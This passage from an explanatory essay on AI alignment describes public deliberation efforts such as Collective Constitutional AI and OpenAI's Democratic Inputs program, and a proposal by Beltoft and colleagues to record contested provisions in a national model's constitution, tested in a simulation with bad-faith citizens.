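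Public deliberation has a longer history but has more often produced written principles than scores. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project involving Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs program funded ten teams across 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). AI companies have explored such efforts but don't seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

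Beltoft and colleagues propose a procedure for recording disagreement. Citizens and a deliberative body would draft a written constitution for a national model and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open until the model is in use). A contested provision would have a main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement over it survives informed discussion, belongs to a group and not just to individuals, and concerns values instead of facts.

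A provision on purity would qualify if the people who score 2 and the people who score 6 formed recognizable groups. The model could then describe both positions, use the main version by default while offering the other as a setting, or pass the question to a human. This is close to a permitted range with reasons for each end. Agnes's view of abortion could appear there in her own words if enough people shared it.

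So far, Beltoft and colleagues have tested the procedure only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. Meeting that condition would be much of the difficulty in a real country, which would have to fill those seats while its citizens disagreed about who was acting in good faith.
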